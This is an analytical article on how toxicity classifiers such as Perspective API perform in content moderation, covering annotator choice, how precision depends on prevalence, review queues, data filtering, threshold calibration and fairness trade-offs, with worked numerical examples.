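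The case for having members of the affected group label comments is that they suffer most from both kinds of error. They read the abuse that a classifier misses, and they lose their own posts when it flags harmless mentions. They may also understand expressions that outsiders misread. Panels drawn from the general population seldom give them much influence. When Goyal and colleagues ran their study, about 4.5% of Americans identified as LGBTQ. If five raters were drawn at random from that population for each comment, 79% of comments would have no LGBTQ rater, and fewer than one in 1,000 would have three or more. Collecting more comments would not change these proportions.

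Labels from one identity group don't necessarily improve a classifier on comments that mention another. Goyal and colleagues trained three classifiers on the same comments, each with labels from a different pool of raters. Compared with the control pool's labels, the LGBTQ pool's labels raised BPSN AUC for "gay", "queer", "homosexual" and "muslim", so harmless comments with those words were less likely to outscore toxic comments. The African American pool's labels raised it for "muslim" but lowered it for "gay" and "queer". Members of a group also hold different beliefs, so a small panel may not represent the whole group.

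A platform that needs a single decision must still choose whose votes should produce it. It could apply the same rule to everyone and still ask LGBTQ raters to label comments about LGBTQ people. In *Jury Learning*, Gordon, Lam and colleagues (2022) propose that developers choose explicitly whose labels a model follows, as if they were selecting a jury. This prevents a majority from overriding a minority by default, but someone still has to choose the jury. A researcher evaluating a classifier doesn't have to choose, because they can report precision and recall separately against each group's labels.

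### Tests that reward shared errors

Some test sets take their labels from Perspective itself. Hartmann and colleagues describe a cycle in which researchers use Perspective's scores to label training data, train a model on those labels, and evaluate the model with Perspective. One of their examples is RealToxicityPrompts, a widely used collection of prompts for testing whether language models produce toxic text.

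To see why this is a problem, suppose a test set has 110 toxic comments. Perspective flags 70 of them, misses the other 40, and wrongly flags 30 harmless comments. If its 100 flags become the reference labels, the results are:

| Classifier | Measured precision | Measured recall | True precision | True recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact copy of Perspective | 100% | 100% | 70% | 64% |
| Classifier that makes no mistakes | 64% | 70% | 100% | 100% |

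The test prefers the copy, and a developer who corrected the copy's mistakes would see its results get worse.

Human labels avoid this extreme, but those that follow Jigsaw's annotation scheme have a milder form of the problem. Hanley and Durumeric (2025) trained a toxicity classifier that outperforms Perspective on the Civil Comments test set. This is evidence that it better predicts the labels raters gave, but not that those labels are right. According to Yue, the raters saw each comment without the one it replied to. A classifier that also ignores context therefore scores no worse on such a test, even where the earlier comment would have changed a reader's judgement.

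Goyal and colleagues' results show how much the choice of test set can matter. They compared their three classifiers with Perspective by ROC AUC:

| Test set | Control labels | LGBTQ labels | African American labels | Perspective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jigsaw's template sentences | 0.973 | 0.987 | 0.972 | 0.994 |
| Civil Comments | 0.903 | 0.869 | 0.914 | 0.974 |
| HateCheck | 0.746 | 0.792 | 0.709 | 0.664 |

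Perspective had far more training data than the other three classifiers. It ranked first on both of Jigsaw's test sets but last on HateCheck, which other researchers built. The classifier trained on LGBTQ raters' labels ranked last on Civil Comments and first on HateCheck. HateCheck isn't a neutral test either, because it labels hate speech while the classifiers predict toxicity. But that mismatch affects all four, so it doesn't by itself explain why their order reversed.

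## What does high recall with low precision mean for moderation?

Precision falls as toxic posts become rarer. A classifier that catches 80% of the abuse can therefore produce mostly correct flags on one site and mostly false alarms on another, even if everyone agrees on the labels.

### From error rates to precision

Let π be the prevalence of toxic posts, R the recall and F the false positive rate. Of N posts, πN are toxic, and the classifier correctly flags πRN of them. The other (1 − π)N posts are harmless, and it wrongly flags (1 − π)FN of those. Precision is the number of correct flags divided by the number of all flags, so N cancels out:

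precision = πR / (πR + (1 − π)F)

The 2025 audit by Hartmann and colleagues supplies two pairs of rates for Perspective. Recall was almost the same on Civil Comments (79.1%) and HateXplain (79.4%), but the false positive rate was 3.3% on the first and 42.3% on the second. Applied to 10,000 posts, these rates give:

| Prevalence | Rates from | Correct flags | Wrong flags | Missed toxic posts | Precision |
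|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | Civil Comments | 79 | 327 | 21 | 19% |
| 1% | HateXplain | 79 | 4,188 | 21 | 2% |
| 5% | Civil Comments | 396 | 314 | 104 | 56% |
| 5% | HateXplain | 397 | 4,019 | 103 | 9% |
| 50% | Civil Comments | 3,955 | 165 | 1,045 | 96% |
| 50% | HateXplain | 3,970 | 2,115 | 1,030 | 65% |

When the share of toxic posts drops from 5% to 1%, the number of correct flags drops by four-fifths, but wrong flags hardly change because nearly all posts are harmless in both cases.

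The same formula can be written as a ratio:

correct flags / wrong flags = (π / (1 − π)) × (R / F)

At 5% prevalence, harmless posts outnumber toxic ones 19 to 1, so recall must be 19 times the false positive rate for half of the flags to be correct. Recall is 24 times the false positive rate on Civil Comments but only 1.9 times on HateXplain. At 1% prevalence, it would have to be 99 times the false positive rate, so a classifier with 79% recall would need a false positive rate of 0.8%. Even if Perspective caught every toxic post at its HateXplain false positive rate, its precision at 5% prevalence would rise only from 9% to 11%.

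Neither dataset is a sample of a live platform. The Civil Comments rates are probably too favourable, since the audit left out the more ambiguous comments. The HateXplain rates are probably too pessimistic for an ordinary forum, where many posts are about topics like football or the weather that give a classifier little reason to flag them. They may be more accurate for a community whose members often discuss the abuse they receive. The formula also holds R and F fixed while prevalence changes, but a site with less abuse usually has different harmless posts too. The table therefore shows what each pair of rates would imply and does not predict the results for a particular site.

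### What happens to a flagged post

The harm from a wrong flag depends on how the site uses flags. The table below compares four uses, again assuming 10,000 posts and 5% prevalence. Where two numbers appear, the first is based on the Civil Comments rates and the second on the HateXplain rates.

| Use of the flag | Who bears a false positive | What a missed case costs | Posts that people must read |
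|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic removal | The author, whose post disappears | The target and other readers see the abuse | None, apart from appeals |
| Queue for human review | The reviewer, and the author if the post has to wait | The abuse stays up unless a user reports it | 710 or 4,416 |
| Warning to the author | The author, who is asked to reword a harmless post | The abuse appears without a prompt to reconsider | Only posts that still exceed the threshold after the warning |
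| Filtering of training data | Groups whose harmless text is lost | A model learns from toxic text | None |

Automatic removal would delete 314 harmless posts at the Civil Comments rates and 4,019 at the HateXplain rates. These losses may be very uneven. Suppose 475 of the 9,500 harmless posts mention a minority and the classifier flags 20% of those, or 95 posts. The overall false positive rate can still be 3.3% if the classifier flags only 2.4% of the rest. People who write about that minority would then lose one in five of their harmless posts that mention it. Those posts would make up 5% of all harmless posts but 30% of the wrong removals.

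Jigsaw's documentation, which ModsysML reproduces, rules out fully automated moderation and says people must have a way to catch and correct mistakes. Conversation AI suggests using the scores to help moderators choose what to review, readers choose what to read, and authors reconsider what they are writing.

Some platforms, such as the gaming platform FACEIT, act first and let people appeal. Toxic messages there fell by 20%, according to Jigsaw, but that figure doesn't measure how many of FACEIT's warnings and bans were mistakes. Appeals correct only the mistakes that people complain about. If appeals restored a tenth of the 4,019 harmless posts that were removed, the other 3,617 would stay deleted.

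In a review queue, a wrong flag mainly wastes a moderator's time. On average, a moderator reads 1 divided by the precision flagged posts to find one toxic post. At 5% prevalence, that is about 1.8 posts at the Civil Comments rates and 11 at the HateXplain rates. Reading posts at random would take 20, so even the worse classifier nearly halves the work. Savings can be larger in practice. Jigsaw reports that Cofina, a Portuguese media company, cut its need for human moderation by 60% on its sports and financial newspapers.

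Low precision still causes harm even with review, because reviewers make mistakes too. If they wrongly uphold one in ten of the 4,019 false alarms, they remove 402 harmless posts, slightly more than the 397 toxic posts the classifier found. At the Civil Comments rates, the same reviewers would wrongly remove about 31 harmless posts.

A warning lets the author decide first whether to reword the comment. In Coral's comment system, moderators see only the comments that still exceed the threshold after that, which takes them less time than reviewing every flag. But abusive authors can get past the classifier by replacing a swear word and keeping the insult. An author whose harmless comment scored high because of the word "gay" may be able to lower the score only by leaving out the word, in which case the wrong flag changes what people say about themselves even though no moderator has removed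 anything.

### A day on Twitter

Finding out what moderators would face on a real platform requires a random sample of its posts. For *HateDay*, Tonneau, Liu and colleagues (2024) randomly sampled 240,000 tweets posted on 21 September 2022: 20,000 for each of eight languages and 20,000 for each of four countries where English is the main language on Twitter. Three annotators labelled each tweet as hateful, offensive but not hateful, or neutral, and the majority decided the final label.

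Tonneau and colleagues used Perspective's identity attack score to rank tweets and reported average precision, the area under the curve that plots precision against recall. A perfect ranking gets 100%, while a random ranking gets roughly the percentage of tweets that are hateful, which averaged 0.7%.

| Sample | Prevalence of hate | Perspective's average precision |
|---|---|---|
| India | 1.7% | 42.9% |
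| German | 1.0% | 18.8% |
| United States | 0.5% | 12.3% |
| English | 0.4% | 10.1% |
| Indonesian | 0.3% | 11.1% |
| Nigeria | 0.3% | 8.6% |
| Kenya | 0.2% | 9.1% |

Perspective did better in French (37.7%) and Spanish (34.1%), and worse in Turkish (6.5%), which it does not officially support. It still beat the freely available hate speech classifiers in most languages. In Nigeria, a classifier trained on Nigerian tweets reached 30.9%, though its developers' definition of hate speech also partly shaped HateDay's annotation guidelines.

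Perspective's average precision in English was 95.1% on HateCheck but 10.1% on these tweets. Tonneau and colleagues conclude that the usual tests greatly overestimate performance in the real world. The tests do greatly underestimate how many flags will be wrong, but much of the drop in average precision comes from the rarity of hate in the tweets. About 69% of HateCheck's sentences are hateful, so a random ranking would get about 69% there and only 0.4% on the English tweets. Perspective therefore still ranks the tweets much better than a random ranking would.

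The false positives included offensive tweets as well as harmless text about identity groups. For each language and country, Tonneau and colleagues examined the 50 tweets that the best classifier scored highest. On average, 32.3% were offensive but not hateful. Offensive tweets were 2.5 times as common as hateful ones in French and 19 times as common in Portuguese, so mistaking even a small share of them for hateful tweets produces many wrong flags. Precision would be higher for a platform that bans all toxic language, because it would want to catch many of these tweets.

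Other false positives were neutral tweets that mentioned hate speech, such as one asking whether a political scientist had called Ukrainians "subhumans". Some replies might have been hateful, but nobody could tell without seeing the tweets they answered.

In 10 of the 12 samples, the hateful tweets that classifiers missed were disproportionately about politics. In German, political hate made up 66% of the total. HateDay counts attacks on a party's supporters, such as "Greens are vermin", as hate speech. Perspective's identity attack score may not be meant to cover these attacks, so some of the missed hate may reflect a difference in definitions.

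Tonneau and colleagues then worked out how many tweets people would have to review. The share of all posts that the classifier flags follows from the definitions of precision and recall:

share to review = recall × prevalence / precision

They found that catching more than 80% of the hate would require people to read at least 10% of all tweets, even with the best classifier for each sample. That would have been 19,300 tweets a day for Kenya and 5.1 million for English. The English figure is more than 460 times the 11,000 comments a day that the New York Times reviewed when it began testing Perspective.

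By the same formula, if those reviewers read 10% of English tweets to catch 80% of the hate, precision is 0.8 × 0.4% / 10%, or 3.2%, so they would read about 31 tweets for each hateful one they found. Reading 1% of tweets would catch between 20% and 40% of the hate for most languages and countries. In English, that would mean a precision between 8% and 16%.

No classifier had both precision and recall above 50% at any threshold. Tonneau and colleagues therefore advise against using public classifiers to remove posts automatically. They say automatic removal would leave users exposed to hate and probably delete harmless posts such as counter speech. Human review can catch most hate, but only if a platform can pay for it.

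These estimates are rough because hate was rare. The Kenyan sample contained only 31 hateful tweets, and the 95% confidence interval for Perspective's average precision there runs from about 3% to 15%. The data also come from one day on one platform. Large platforms have private classifiers, user reports and information about each account, which may let them find more hate while reviewing fewer posts.

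### Which posts should a moderator see?

If moderators can't read every flagged post, the order in which they read them matters. *Measuring and Improving Model-Moderator Collaboration using Uncertainty Estimation* (Kivlichan, Lin and colleagues, 2021) compares the obvious choice, starting with the highest toxicity scores, with starting where the classifier is least certain. The researchers, from Jigsaw and Google Research, tested several versions of a classifier trained on Wikipedia comments.

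For a comment that the classifier considers toxic with probability p, they measured uncertainty as:

uncertainty = p(1 − p)

The uncertainty of a score p, measured as p(1 − p), is highest at p = 0.5, where it equals 0.25, and falls to 0.0475 at both 0.05 and 0.95. A moderator who starts with the most uncertain comments therefore reads those scored near 0.5 first, and the classifier alone decides about comments with very high or very low scores.

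To compare the two orders, Kivlichan and colleagues measured review efficiency, the share of comments sent to a moderator that the classifier would otherwise have got wrong. If moderators review a share α of all comments and are always right, then:

combined accuracy = classifier's accuracy + α × review efficiency

Suppose a classifier is right about 92% of comments and moderators review 10% of them. Combined accuracy rises to 96% if the classifier was wrong about 40% of the reviewed comments, but only to 93% if it was wrong about 10% of them.

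Starting with uncertain comments raised review efficiency by more than 30 percentage points. On Wikipedia comments, it improved the ROC AUC of the combined system more than any change to the classifier did. The efficiency advantage disappeared when moderators could review a large share of comments, and did so sooner on a million comments from Civil Comments, about 2.5% of which the researchers counted as toxic. They attribute this to false positives being more common than false negatives. A moderator who reads many of the highest-scoring comments will eventually correct many false positives.

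Having moderators first review the comments the classifier is least certain about could make things worse for reclaimed slurs and counter speech. Kivlichan and colleagues warn that a classifier may be confidently wrong about them because it relies on particular words. If a harmless comment with a reclaimed slur scores 0.95, this method puts it near the back of the queue, and the system treats it as toxic without anyone having read it. A moderator who started with the highest scores would see it early. One training method that the researchers had hoped would reduce such bias made the classifier's uncertainty a poorer guide to its mistakes.

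The best order for reviewing comments therefore depends on what happens to those that no moderator reads. If the site publishes them, moderators should see the highest-scoring comments first, because those contain most of the abuse. If the site removes those with high scores, some of the most harmful mistakes will be among the highest-scoring comments. For sites where only a moderator can remove a comment, Kivlichan and colleagues suggest trying a mixture of high-scoring and uncertain comments.

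Jigsaw's documentation describes both approaches. A site with few moderators might hold only comments that score 0.9 or more, while a large publisher that reads every comment might spend extra time on those scoring between 0.3 and 0.7. The experiment doesn't show how well either approach works with human moderators, because its moderators were simulated and never made a mistake.

### Filtering training data

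Hartmann and colleagues' 2026 review of Perspective research found 29 papers that used the tool to remove toxic text from language models' training data. When Perspective wrongly flags text in this setting, no author or moderator is there to catch the mistake. Jigsaw's Lucy Vasserman warned in Tech Brew (2023) that it is easy to remove too much text, which can bias the model.

Welbl, Glaese and colleagues at DeepMind measured this effect in *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (2021). They took C4, a large collection of web pages, removed every document that Perspective scored above a chosen threshold, and trained language models with 1.4 billion parameters on the rest. They then gave each model the opening words of harmless texts and had it write 25 continuations of each. The last column shows how often at least one of the 25 scored above 0.5 on Perspective.

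| Documents removed | Share of documents left | Chance of a high-scoring continuation |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 44% |
| Above 0.2 | 85% | 28% |
| Above 0.1 | 57% | 20% |
| Above 0.05 | 22% | 17% |

Human raters agreed that filtering made the models less toxic. But the strictest filter removed 78% of the documents, and fewer than one in 100 of those can have scored 0.5 or higher, because only 0.6% of C4 does. The experiment used an extreme threshold for this filter, far below the 0.9 or 0.95 that Jigsaw recommends for filtering.

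The filtered models became worse at predicting text in general, and the decline was uneven. The unfiltered model predicted sentences about female and male actors almost equally well, but after filtering it did worse on those about women. Predictions worsened more for text about Hispanic Americans than for text about any other ethnic group tested, and more for tweets in African American English than for tweets in the variety associated with white Americans. Perspective had scored 27.9% of the African American English tweets above 0.5, compared with 15.4% of the other set.

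Welbl and colleagues also found that the word "gay" appeared in 0.7% of the unfiltered model's output but in 4.1% of the output that Perspective scored above 0.5. Text containing the word was therefore about six times as likely as average to score that high. With the most strictly filtered model, the word appeared in 30.2% of high-scoring text. The share of high-scoring text containing "muslim" rose from 3.9% with the unfiltered model to 11.7% with the most strictly filtered one.

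These figures alone don't prove that the flags were wrong, because a language model can write abuse about gay people. One of the researchers therefore read 50 randomly chosen continuations and judged 32% to be false positives, 34% toxic and 34% unclear. Precision on this sample could be between 34% and 68%, depending on how many of the unclear cases were toxic. This is weak evidence, because the sample is small and only one person judged it.

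The rise to 30.2% is expected when a classifier stays the same and the text becomes less toxic. Filtering reduced the amount of abuse the model wrote, but harmless mentions of gay people could still get high scores, so they made up a larger share of the high-scoring text that remained. Human ratings fit this explanation. After the strongest measures against toxicity, raters judged most of the text that Perspective rated as probably toxic to be harmless.

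A developer who relies on Perspective's scores could easily misread this result. If the remaining flags are mostly false positives, the simplest way to reduce them is to make the model stop mentioning the groups named in the flagged text. Its toxicity score would improve, but it would become less useful to those groups. Welbl and colleagues tested a fairly small model from 2021, so the effects may differ in size in current models, but any filter that removes harmless text about a group creates the same risk.

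### When false alarms are worth accepting

High recall is easiest to justify when missing a post could be disastrous and checking one takes little time. At 1% prevalence and the HateXplain rates, a moderator reads about 54 flagged posts to find one toxic post, which takes nine minutes at ten seconds a post. If that post is a credible threat to kill someone, few people would call the nine minutes a waste, even though 98% of the flags were wrong.

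A flag is worth checking if the chance that it is right, multiplied by the value of preventing the harm, exceeds the value of the time a moderator spends reading the post. At 2% precision, preventing the harm has to be worth at least 50 times as much as that time. That is plausible for threats of violence but not for mild rudeness. Perspective's toxicity score covers both, so a site that follows this argument would do better to select posts for review by their threat score.

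The argument also requires that harmless posts stay visible, or wait only briefly, while someone checks them. Moderators have to recognise counter speech and reclaimed slurs, or they will turn false alarms into wrongful removals. They also need enough time to check each post, which is possible with 54 posts but not with 5.1 million a day.

Reading abuse all day can also harm moderators' well-being. When Welbl and colleagues asked the people who rated their models' output about their well-being, 62% said at least once that the task affected them more negatively than similar work without toxic language. At most 30% of the texts they were given had a Perspective score above 0.5. The many harmless posts in a low-precision queue may be easier to read, but moderators still have to read every toxic post the classifier catches.

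Most of Perspective's users seem to have preferred fewer false alarms. VentureBeat's *How bias creeps into the AI designed to detect toxicity* reports that, according to Jigsaw, most of them, including the New York Times, set the threshold between 0.7 and 0.9. If a newspaper's moderators read comments before publication, they can still catch an insult that the classifier misses. If a site publishes everything below the threshold without review, the same setting exposes its readers to more of the abuse.

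## Can a different threshold solve the problem?

A newspaper that raises Perspective's threshold from 0.7 to 0.9 gets fewer false alarms but misses more abuse. To decide whether the change is worthwhile, it has to judge how much harm each kind of error does and know how likely a comment with a given score is to be toxic. Perspective's score doesn't give that probability directly.

### Weighing a wrong flag against a miss

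Suppose that a score is calibrated, so a comment scored p has a probability p of being toxic. Let c_FP be the cost of a wrong flag and c_FN the cost of missing a toxic comment, and assume that correct decisions cost nothing. If the site flags the comment, it is wrong with probability 1 − p, so the expected cost is (1 − p) × c_FP. If the site leaves the comment alone, the expected cost is p × c_FN. Flagging is cheaper when (1 − p) × c_FP is less than p × c_FN, which gives a simple rule:

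flag if p > c_FP / (c_FP + c_FN)

A site that removes flagged comments automatically and considers wrongly removing a comment four times as bad as missing a toxic one should set its threshold at 4 / (4 + 1), or 0.8. If a comment has a 70% chance of being toxic, the expected harm is 0.3 × 4 = 1.2 from removing it and 0.7 × 1 = 0.7 from leaving it, so the site should leave it up. At 90%, the figures are 0.4 and 0.9, so the site should remove it.

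The same site might instead send flagged comments to a moderator, who would lose only a few seconds reading each wrongly flagged one. If a missed insult is 19 times as bad as a wrong flag, the threshold drops to 1/20, or 0.05.

The same rule also shows how any given threshold weighs the two errors. On a calibrated score, a threshold of 0.5 implies that a wrong flag and a miss are equally bad, 0.7 implies that a wrong flag is 2.3 times as bad as a miss, and 0.9 implies that it is nine times as bad.

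### From Perspective's score to a probability

The cost rule needs a probability that is accurate for the site's own comments. Jigsaw normalised Perspective's scores on an even mix of toxic and harmless text. Most sites receive a much smaller share of toxic text, so the same score there means a lower probability of toxicity.

If the scores were calibrated on that even mix, one could correct them with Bayes' rule. In an even mix, the odds that a random text is toxic are 1 to 1. The odds for a text with score s, which are s / (1 − s), therefore show how much more common that score is among toxic texts than among harmless ones. If this ratio is the same on a site with prevalence π, then:

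odds of toxicity = s / (1 − s) × π / (1 − π)

For a score of 0.9 at 5% prevalence, the odds are 9 × 1/19, or 0.47. To turn odds into a probability, one divides them by 1 plus the odds, which gives 0.47 / 1.47, or 32%. The table shows the results for other scores:

| Score | Probability at 1% prevalence | At 5% | At 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1% | 5% | 20% |
| 0.7 | 2% | 11% | 37% |
| 0.8 | 4% | 17% | 50% |
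| 0.9 | 8% | 32% | 69% |
| 0.95 | 16% | 50% | 83% |

These probabilities apply to comments with exactly that score. Precision at a threshold of 0.9 would be higher than 32%, because the flagged comments include those that score 0.95 or 0.99.

The correction can reverse which error a threshold treats as worse. Someone who thinks a wrong flag is nine times as bad as a miss might choose a threshold of 0.9. At 5% prevalence, a comment that scores 0.9 has only a 32% chance of being toxic, so flagging it makes sense only if a wrong flag is at most about half as bad as a miss. The site that wanted to remove only comments with at least an 80% chance of being toxic would need a threshold of about 0.987.

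### Why the corrected score is still unreliable

Researchers disagree about whether Perspective's scores are calibrated. *RealToxicityPrompts* (2020) treats a score as a probability because Jigsaw calibrated the model with isotonic regression, a method that matches scores to observed frequencies without changing their order. Hartmann and colleagues say the scores don't correspond to any real-world quantity. Both could be true, since scores can match the frequencies in an artificial dataset but not those elsewhere.

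Jigsaw's calibration may also have had a more modest purpose. Vidgen, Staton and colleagues (2020) understood its main aim to be keeping 0.8 a useful cutoff for moderation whenever Jigsaw updated the model, though they note in *Recalibrating classifiers for interpretable abusive content detection* that Jigsaw had not published the full method.

Good calibration on the even mix would still hold only on average. Suppose half of the texts scored 0.7 name a minority, and 50% of those are toxic, compared with 90% of the other half. Overall, 70% are toxic, so the score is calibrated. But it is too high for texts that name the minority and too low for the others, and the correction for prevalence doesn't change this.

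Vidgen and colleagues tested Perspective's scores on tweets sent to candidates in the UK's 2017 general election. They picked 1,000 tweets from the 8.93 million they collected, 50 from each 0.05-wide band of scores. Five annotators labelled each tweet using Jigsaw's definition of toxicity, and the majority label was used. Tweets scored about 0.7 had an estimated probability of being toxic of only 0.2.

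The correction formula would give the same result if about 10% of the tweets were toxic, so prevalence alone could explain the gap. But the choice of annotators mattered too. One annotator called 12 of the 1,000 tweets toxic and another called 103, so a score calibrated to one person's judgement would be badly calibrated to another's.

*Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives* (2021) also found that people called fewer comments toxic than the scores would suggest. In every band of Perspective scores, including 0.9 and above, participants rated at least as many comments benign as toxic. The study deliberately sampled many comments that people disagreed about, so it probably exaggerates the mismatch.

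A site can calibrate the scores itself instead of relying on Jigsaw's calibration. Vidgen and colleagues recommend labelling a sample spread evenly over the scores and fitting a curve that converts each score to a probability. They fitted a curve to 80% of their tweets and tested it on the other 20% using the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome (1 for toxic, 0 for non-toxic). The curve reduced the Brier score from 0.25 to 0.06. Giving every tweet a probability of 0.5 would also have scored 0.25, so the original scores were no better than that when used as probabilities, although they ranked the tweets well (ROC AUC was 0.899). The gains from labelling more tweets were already shrinking by 1,000 tweets.

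Researchers who only want to count abuse then don't need a threshold. If 50 tweets each have a 0.2 probability of being toxic, about 10 of them should be toxic, even though none would reach a threshold of 0.5. Avoiding a threshold matters most for small samples. The candidate Ivan Lewis received ten tweets with scores above 0.7 but only two above 0.8, so the choice of threshold changed the measured amount of abuse fivefold and also changed when the abuse seemed to occur.

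### The thresholds people use

Jigsaw advises social scientists to try thresholds of 0.7 or 0.9, but researchers report its advice inconsistently. Vidgen and colleagues wrote that Perspective recommends 0.8. Nogara, Pierri and colleagues (2023) write in *Toxic Bias* that its documentation recommends 0.7, and *The Constant in HATE* (2024) gives the documentation's recommendation as 0.75. Jigsaw may have changed its advice over time, or the researchers may have read advice meant for different uses.

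*RealToxicityPrompts* uses a threshold of 0.5, which would be a natural choice if the score were a probability and false positives and false negatives were equally bad. But on a stream where 5% of texts are toxic, the correction formula converts a score of 0.5 to a 5% probability, so a comment at the threshold is no more likely to be toxic than one picked at random.

Other researchers chose a threshold by testing several on labelled text. *The Structure of Toxic Conversations on Twitter* (2021) settled on 0.531 to balance precision and recall. *Sadness, Anger, or Anxiety* (2023) tried thresholds in steps of 0.1 and chose 0.6, which gave the highest accuracy, 95%. Maximising accuracy treats a wrong flag and a miss as equally bad, and accuracy is a weak test when toxic posts are rare. If 5% of posts are toxic, a classifier that flags nothing is also 95% accurate.

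How well a tuned threshold works depends on the sample used to tune it. *Understanding Longitudinal Behaviors of Toxic Accounts on Reddit* (2022) measured precision for every Perspective score at each threshold from 0 to 1, in steps of 0.01, on 16,000 Reddit comments rated by crowd workers. But the sample contained too few non-toxic comments, and the paper warns that precision might differ on a random sample of Reddit. It would probably be lower, because toxic comments are rarer there.

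### The same number in another tool or language

Detoxify and Perspective API scores aren't interchangeable, although a reply on GitHub describes Detoxify's as probabilities "similar to the Perspective API ones". In *The Content Moderator's Dilemma*, Habibi, Hovy and Schwarz (2024) ran both tools on the same five million political tweets from the United States. The scores had a correlation of 0.85, so the tools broadly agreed on which tweets were more toxic, but the average score was 0.19 from Perspective and 0.11 from Detoxify.

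One possible reason is that Jigsaw normalised Perspective on an even mix of toxic and non-toxic comments, whereas toxic comments were a minority in Detoxify's training data. The averages don't show how many tweets each tool scored above 0.7, so they can't be used to convert a threshold for one tool into a threshold for the other. A user switching from Perspective to Detoxify could instead find the Detoxify threshold that flags the same share of a sample as the old Perspective threshold. That would keep moderators' workload about the same, but Detoxify would flag some different comments and make different errors.

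Even within Perspective, the effect of a threshold can depend on the language. Nogara and colleagues machine-translated 10,000 German tweets about COVID-19 vaccines into English and scored both versions. At a threshold of 0.7, a moderator would remove ten times more tweets in German than in English. Machine translation might soften insults, so they also translated Italian tweets into both German and English, and German again scored higher. Ten exact values also accounted for more than 10% of the German scores, which suggests a fault in the model rather than a difference in how Germans write.

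### When the model changes

A threshold that suits one version of a model may not suit the next. Jigsaw retrained Perspective repeatedly, and users could not choose an older version or count on being told about a new one. Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues measured the effect in *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research* (2023) by rescoring RealToxicityPrompts, a set of 100,000 sentences from web pages, each split into a prompt for a language model and the original continuation.

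In the published scores from 2020, 21,744 prompts were above 0.5, compared with 11,676 in February 2023. Pozzobon and colleagues describe this as a 49% reduction, though these counts give 46%. About 10,000 prompts moved from toxic to non-toxic, and 232 moved the other way.

Some of the changes corrected obvious mistakes. The score for a sentence about Semen Padang, an Indonesian football club, fell from 0.87 to 0.01. "Black" and "white" were among the prominent words in prompts that moved from toxic to non-toxic, which may mean the newer model made fewer false alarms on identity terms. But Pozzobon and colleagues compared old scores with new ones, not with human labels, so some of these prompts may be abuse that the newer model missed.

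The way the sentences were chosen probably exaggerates the drop. RealToxicityPrompts took 25,000 sentences from each quarter of Perspective's scale, so many were included because the old model had scored them high. Some of those scores were mistakes, and a new model is unlikely to repeat all of them. Its scores for these sentences would tend to fall even if it were no more lenient on ordinary text.

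Rescoring also affected results that didn't depend on this selection. HELM, a benchmark that compares language models, measured how often Perspective flagged each model's output. Pozzobon and colleagues rescored the same output in April 2023, when HELM was only about six months old. The results changed for 13 of 37 models, causing 24 changes in the ranking. OpenAI's text-curie-001 rose from 35th to 23rd place.

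Detoxify users can avoid this problem by keeping the same weights, although the comments on their site may still change. Perspective users won't be able to retest a threshold once the service closes. Hartmann and colleagues have published Perspective's scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 datasets, so people will at least be able to compare a replacement with the version that produced those scores.

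### A separate threshold for each group

If naming a group inflates a comment's score, a site could require a higher score before it flags comments that mention the group. Jin and colleagues did the equivalent by correcting scores for the average shift associated with each group. For comments that mention Black people, this raised precision but lowered recall.

The invented figures below show how a site could use this method to equalise false positive rates. Each set contains 1,000 comments.

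| Comments | Threshold | False positive rate | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mention the group (720 harmless, 280 toxic) | 0.7 | 20% | 90% | 64% |
| Mention the group (720 harmless, 280 toxic) | 0.85 | 5% | 65% | 83% |
| Don't mention the group (920 harmless, 80 toxic) | 0.7 | 5% | 80% | 58% |

Raising the threshold to 0.85 for comments that mention the group prevents 108 wrong flags and makes the false positive rates equal. But the site misses another 70 toxic comments that mention the group, so the people whose harmless comments it no longer flags will also see more abuse. Recall for comments that mention the group used to be higher than for other comments and is now lower.

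To apply such thresholds, the site must work out which group a comment mentions. A list of words would miss some mentions. Detoxify's "unbiased" model can predict mentions of nine identities, but its mistakes would put comments under the wrong threshold. The site would also need a rule for comments that mention several groups.

People could also exploit the higher threshold by adding a group's name to an insult. Hartmann and colleagues' 2025 audit found that naming a group changed the scores of hateful sentences less than those of harmless ones. Suppose an insult scores 0.80 and the site normally flags text at 0.7. If adding the word "gay" raises the score only to 0.82, the site would no longer flag the insult, because the threshold for text that names a group is 0.85.

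Group-specific thresholds can also correct poor calibration. If a score of 0.7 means a 50% chance of toxicity for comments about gay people but 90% for other comments, a site can label a sample of each and convert their scores to probabilities separately. It can then apply the same probability threshold to all comments, chosen by weighing the harm of false positives against that of false negatives. This minimises the total harm from errors if each type of error is equally harmful for every group, but it doesn't generally make the error rates equal.

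### Why the rates cannot all be equal

One might hope to find thresholds that give every group the same precision, recall and false positive rate. If toxic comments are more common in one group's comments than in another's, no imperfect classifier can do this. With precision P, recall R, false positive rate F and prevalence π, the precision formula rearranges to:

F = R × π / (1 − π) × (1 − P) / P

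If two groups have the same R and P, only π / (1 − π) can differ on the right-hand side. When it does, F must differ too, unless the classifier never wrongly flags anything, which makes F zero for both groups, or catches no toxic comments. Chouldechova (2017) derived this result in *Fair Prediction with Disparate Impact* for scores that predict whether criminal defendants will reoffend, but it holds for any yes-or-no prediction.

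In Civil Comments, 28% of comments that mentioned homosexual people were toxic, compared with 14% of those that mentioned women. Suppose a classifier has 80% recall and a 5% false positive rate for both groups. Its precision is 86% for comments about homosexual people but only 72% for comments about women. To reach 86% precision for comments about women without losing recall, it would need to lower their false positive rate to 2.1%. It would then be 2.4 times as likely to flag a harmless comment about homosexual people as a harmless comment about women.

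A site therefore has to choose which inequality to accept. If false positive rates are equal, harmless comments are equally likely to be flagged whichever group they mention. Equal precision lets moderators trust flags equally across groups, but if recall is also equal, it allows a higher rate of wrong flags on harmless comments about the most abused groups. Equal false positive rates are the better target for a site worried about silencing those groups, provided it also checks how much abuse it misses.

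### Texts that no threshold can separate

Changing the threshold changes which comments are flagged, but not how they rank by score. If a harmless comment scores higher than a hostile one, any threshold that flags the hostile comment also flags the harmless one.

In Goyal and colleagues' study, a comment objecting to anti-gay bigotry scored 0.77, and one calling homosexuality a deviation scored 0.74. The LGBTQ raters labeled only the second comment toxic. A threshold of 0.74 flags both comments, 0.76 flags only the one objecting to bigotry, and 0.78 flags neither.

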